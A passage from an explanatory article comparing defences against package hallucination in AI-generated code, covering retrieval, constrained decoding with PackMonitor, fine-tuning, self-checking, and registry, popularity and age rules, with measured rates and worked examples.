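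The list left out more than 96% of the packages on PyPI at the time. If a niche task needs one of the missing packages, the search program still returns five popular ones. The model may ignore all five and invent a name, or it may recommend one that doesn't suit the task, which lowers the hallucination rate without helping the developer.

#### Different results in Rust

Zheng and colleagues tried a similar method with the 10,000 most downloaded Rust crates and found almost no benefit. The rate fell by 1.92 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 0.96 for OpenCoder, and rose by 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

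This may have more to do with the measurements than with Rust. Many of the supposed inventions in that study were real modules, and others look like parsing errors, which a list of crates can't correct. Zheng and colleagues did add a list of standard Rust modules to the prompt, but the parser could still have counted correct uses of them as errors. They suggest future tools should distinguish modules from crates, check for names that are close to real ones, and compare the code with the project's `Cargo.toml`.

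*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* asked models for lists of packages and found that retrieval worked very well in Rust. The table shows average rates for the eight small models in that study.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Retrieving real packages | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
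| Self-checking | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Always choosing the likeliest token | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |

Retrieval lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, taking Gemma 1B's from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or search settings. Retrieval evidently needs testing in each language before developers rely on it.

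The tasks all came from popular packages, so these results don't show how well retrieval works for obscure ones. Even on these tasks, models named the package the task was based on only about 23% of the time, averaged over the models and defences in that part of the study. Other packages may have worked equally well, but a low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model has found the best package.

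#### Planted names

When the request contained a nonexistent package, either retrieval or self-checking also had the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations. For Gemma 4B in Python, retrieval cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. But none of the defences helped Gemma 1B in Ruby, where the rate was 83.7% without any defence.

Methods that only change how the model picks tokens were unreliable here. The prompt already contains the false name, which makes the model more likely to repeat it, and these methods add no outside evidence that the name is false.

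#### Drawing out knowledge the model already has

One method compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers, on the theory that later layers contain more factual knowledge. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to decide when to make this comparison and reports improvements of up to 9.23 percentage points on invented packages.

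In the comparison of defences, a version of this method raised the average rate from 29.7% to 33.8%. The two DeepSeek models account for the increase, and without them the average fell from 29.3% to 25.2%. The researchers replaced the trained system with a simple rule based on the model's uncertainty, so this was not a full test of the original method.

In any case, the method can only bring out names that the model has stored.

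### Restricting output to registered names

A model can't invent a package if it can only write names from a list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built a system that enforces this for Python install commands. It works as follows:

1. PackMonitor turns a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of which characters can follow each partial name.
2. It watches the model's output for `pip install` in a block of code and leaves all other text alone.
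3. After `pip install`, it finds the tokens that would keep the partial name consistent with at least one registered name.
4. It gives every other token a probability of zero, and the model picks from those that remain.
5. It allows the name to end only when the text matches a complete registered name. If the command lists several packages, it repeats the process for each.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on requests that another model wrote to provoke invented packages. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. It made answers take 7–28% longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. Building the map takes about four seconds, but PackMonitor can save and reuse it.

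#### How a real but wrong name gets through

Protocol Buffers is a data format from Google, and its Python package is called `protobuf`. Liu and colleagues note that a model may instead write `google-protobuf`, because programs import it as `google.protobuf`. Suppose a registry contains only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-genai`, and the model starts with "google":

| Text after `pip install` | Tokens the system allows | Model's choice |
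|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | `google`, `protobuf` | `google` |
| `google` | `-` | `-` |
| `google-` | `auth`, `genai` | `auth` |
| `google-auth` | end of name | end of name |

The model would have written "protobuf" in the third step, but no registered name starts with `google-protobuf`. It can't remove the "google-" it has already written, so it writes the name of a package for signing in to Google services. PackMonitor has prevented a hallucination, but the developer gets the wrong package and no error message.

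Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They found that PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, which they attribute to it acting only on install commands. HumanEval therefore can't show whether the packages in those commands are suitable.

PackMonitor's list includes obscure packages as well as popular ones, which is an advantage over the retrieval lists. But it contains only names, so a model that doesn't know which package controls a certain instrument still has to guess. The list also needs regular updates, or the system will block new packages. PackMonitor doesn't yet cover files that list a project's dependencies, and it needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step. Developers can therefore add it to an open model, but only the provider could build it into a closed one.

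### Changing the model or asking it to check itself

Fine-tuning had the largest effect of the three remedies that Spracklen and colleagues tested. They trained the models further on 560,000 earlier answers after removing the invented packages. DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, lower than any OpenAI model's in the study.

But the training also made DeepSeek much worse at programming. Its score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues report different scores for the same fine-tuned models, but also show a large drop for DeepSeek, from 72.6% to 45.7%. They found that the models often failed to follow instructions for formatting their answers.

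This kind of fine-tuning probably doesn't teach a model much about niche packages. Language models wrote the training answers, so the answers included only packages that some model had already named, and most of the prompts were about popular topics. The fine-tuned models may mainly have learned to stick to familiar packages. A developer could instead fine-tune a model on the documentation of niche tools, but would have to retrain it as those tools changed.

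#### Self-checking

To test self-checking, Spracklen and colleagues prompted the model to classify each package it had named as valid or invalid. If it labeled a package invalid, they prompted it to answer again without that package, up to five times. This helped DeepSeek a little but CodeLlama hardly at all, because CodeLlama tends to label every package valid. In Rust, a similar method lowered the rate of invented packages by 2 to 3 percentage points.

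Self-checking works better for some models than for others. In the comparison of eight small models, it was the best defence for Llama 8B in all four languages, and cut that model's rate of invented packages in Python from 24.5% to 10.8%. But self-checking gives a model no new information, so it is least reliable for obscure packages.

#### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a model's weights to make it forget something, such as an invented name. This could help with names that models produce often, including those that all five of Churilov's models invented. But it doesn't teach the model the right name, so the model may invent another wrong one. It is also less practical for niche tasks, where developers would first have to find many wrong names that each appear rarely.

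### Why a registered package may still be wrong

The simplest defence is to look up each name in the registry before installing it. This catches unregistered names, but installing those would have failed anyway, so the check is mainly useful for letting an agent correct itself before it runs the command. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, the check offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name, because the attacker's package will pass.

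The name may also belong to the wrong package, as with `tabula`, `faiss` and `haystack`.

Schipper checked the packages that coding agents had proposed on one computer in August 2026 against package registries. The records contained 121 install commands with 34 different package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it was a false alarm caused by a private tool that Schipper had written but never published.

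An early version of Schipper's script also mistook the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names. All three existed in a registry, although "binaries" had no published versions. The sample is small, but it shows that a meaningless name can easily pass an existence check.

A better check is to compare the package's description with the developer's task and confirm that the project's own website or code repository gives the same install name. This would catch `tabula`, whose description doesn't mention PDF files. The check is weaker against an attacker, who can copy a real project's description and link to its repository, so the project's own pages have to point to the package. Even then, the documentation can be wrong, as with the unregistered package names in some companies' `llms.txt` files.

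### The cost of popularity and age rules

A stricter defence is to allow only packages that many people use, or only those that have existed for some time. Both rules can stop an attacker who has just registered an invented name, but they also block legitimate packages. The table shows how three rules would treat some hypothetical packages.

| Package | Must exist | Must be among the 20,000 most popular | Must be at least 30 days old |
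|---|---|---|---|
| Malware registered yesterday | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Malware registered six months ago, few users | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Unrelated package from 2012, few users | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Niche tool from 2018, few users | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Niche tool released last week | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The popularity rule stops the malware and the unrelated package, but it also blocks both niche tools. PyPI has about 857,000 names, so a list of 20,000 would exclude nearly 98% of them. Most developers would rarely notice, because they mainly use popular packages, but a developer who works with unusual instruments or file formats might need an exception for almost every project.

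Spracklen and colleagues call such lists "blunt and reactive" and note that they need constant checking and updating. A rule based on download counts could favour an attacker's package over a legitimate niche one, because many niche packages probably never get as many downloads as the empty `huggingface-cli` package did in three months.

An age rule is much less likely to block established niche tools, since it doesn't depend on how many people use them. It gives registries and security companies time to find malware before anyone installs it. But an attacker can register a name and wait, and the bait packages in the PromptMink campaign stayed available for months. The rule also delays the use of genuine new packages.

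For niche work, it may be better for these rules to trigger a review than an automatic block. A person could then confirm the name on the project's own site and approve the package once for the whole team. The reviewer has to check carefully, because a legitimate niche package can look a lot like a suspicious one, with few downloads, a single maintainer and hardly any mentions elsewhere.

Restricting a model's output to a list of popular packages would be especially risky for niche tasks. PackMonitor accepts custom lists, so a company could set up such a restriction. The model could then not write an obscure tool's name in an install command, even if it could otherwise produce the name correctly, and might suggest a popular but unsuitable package instead.
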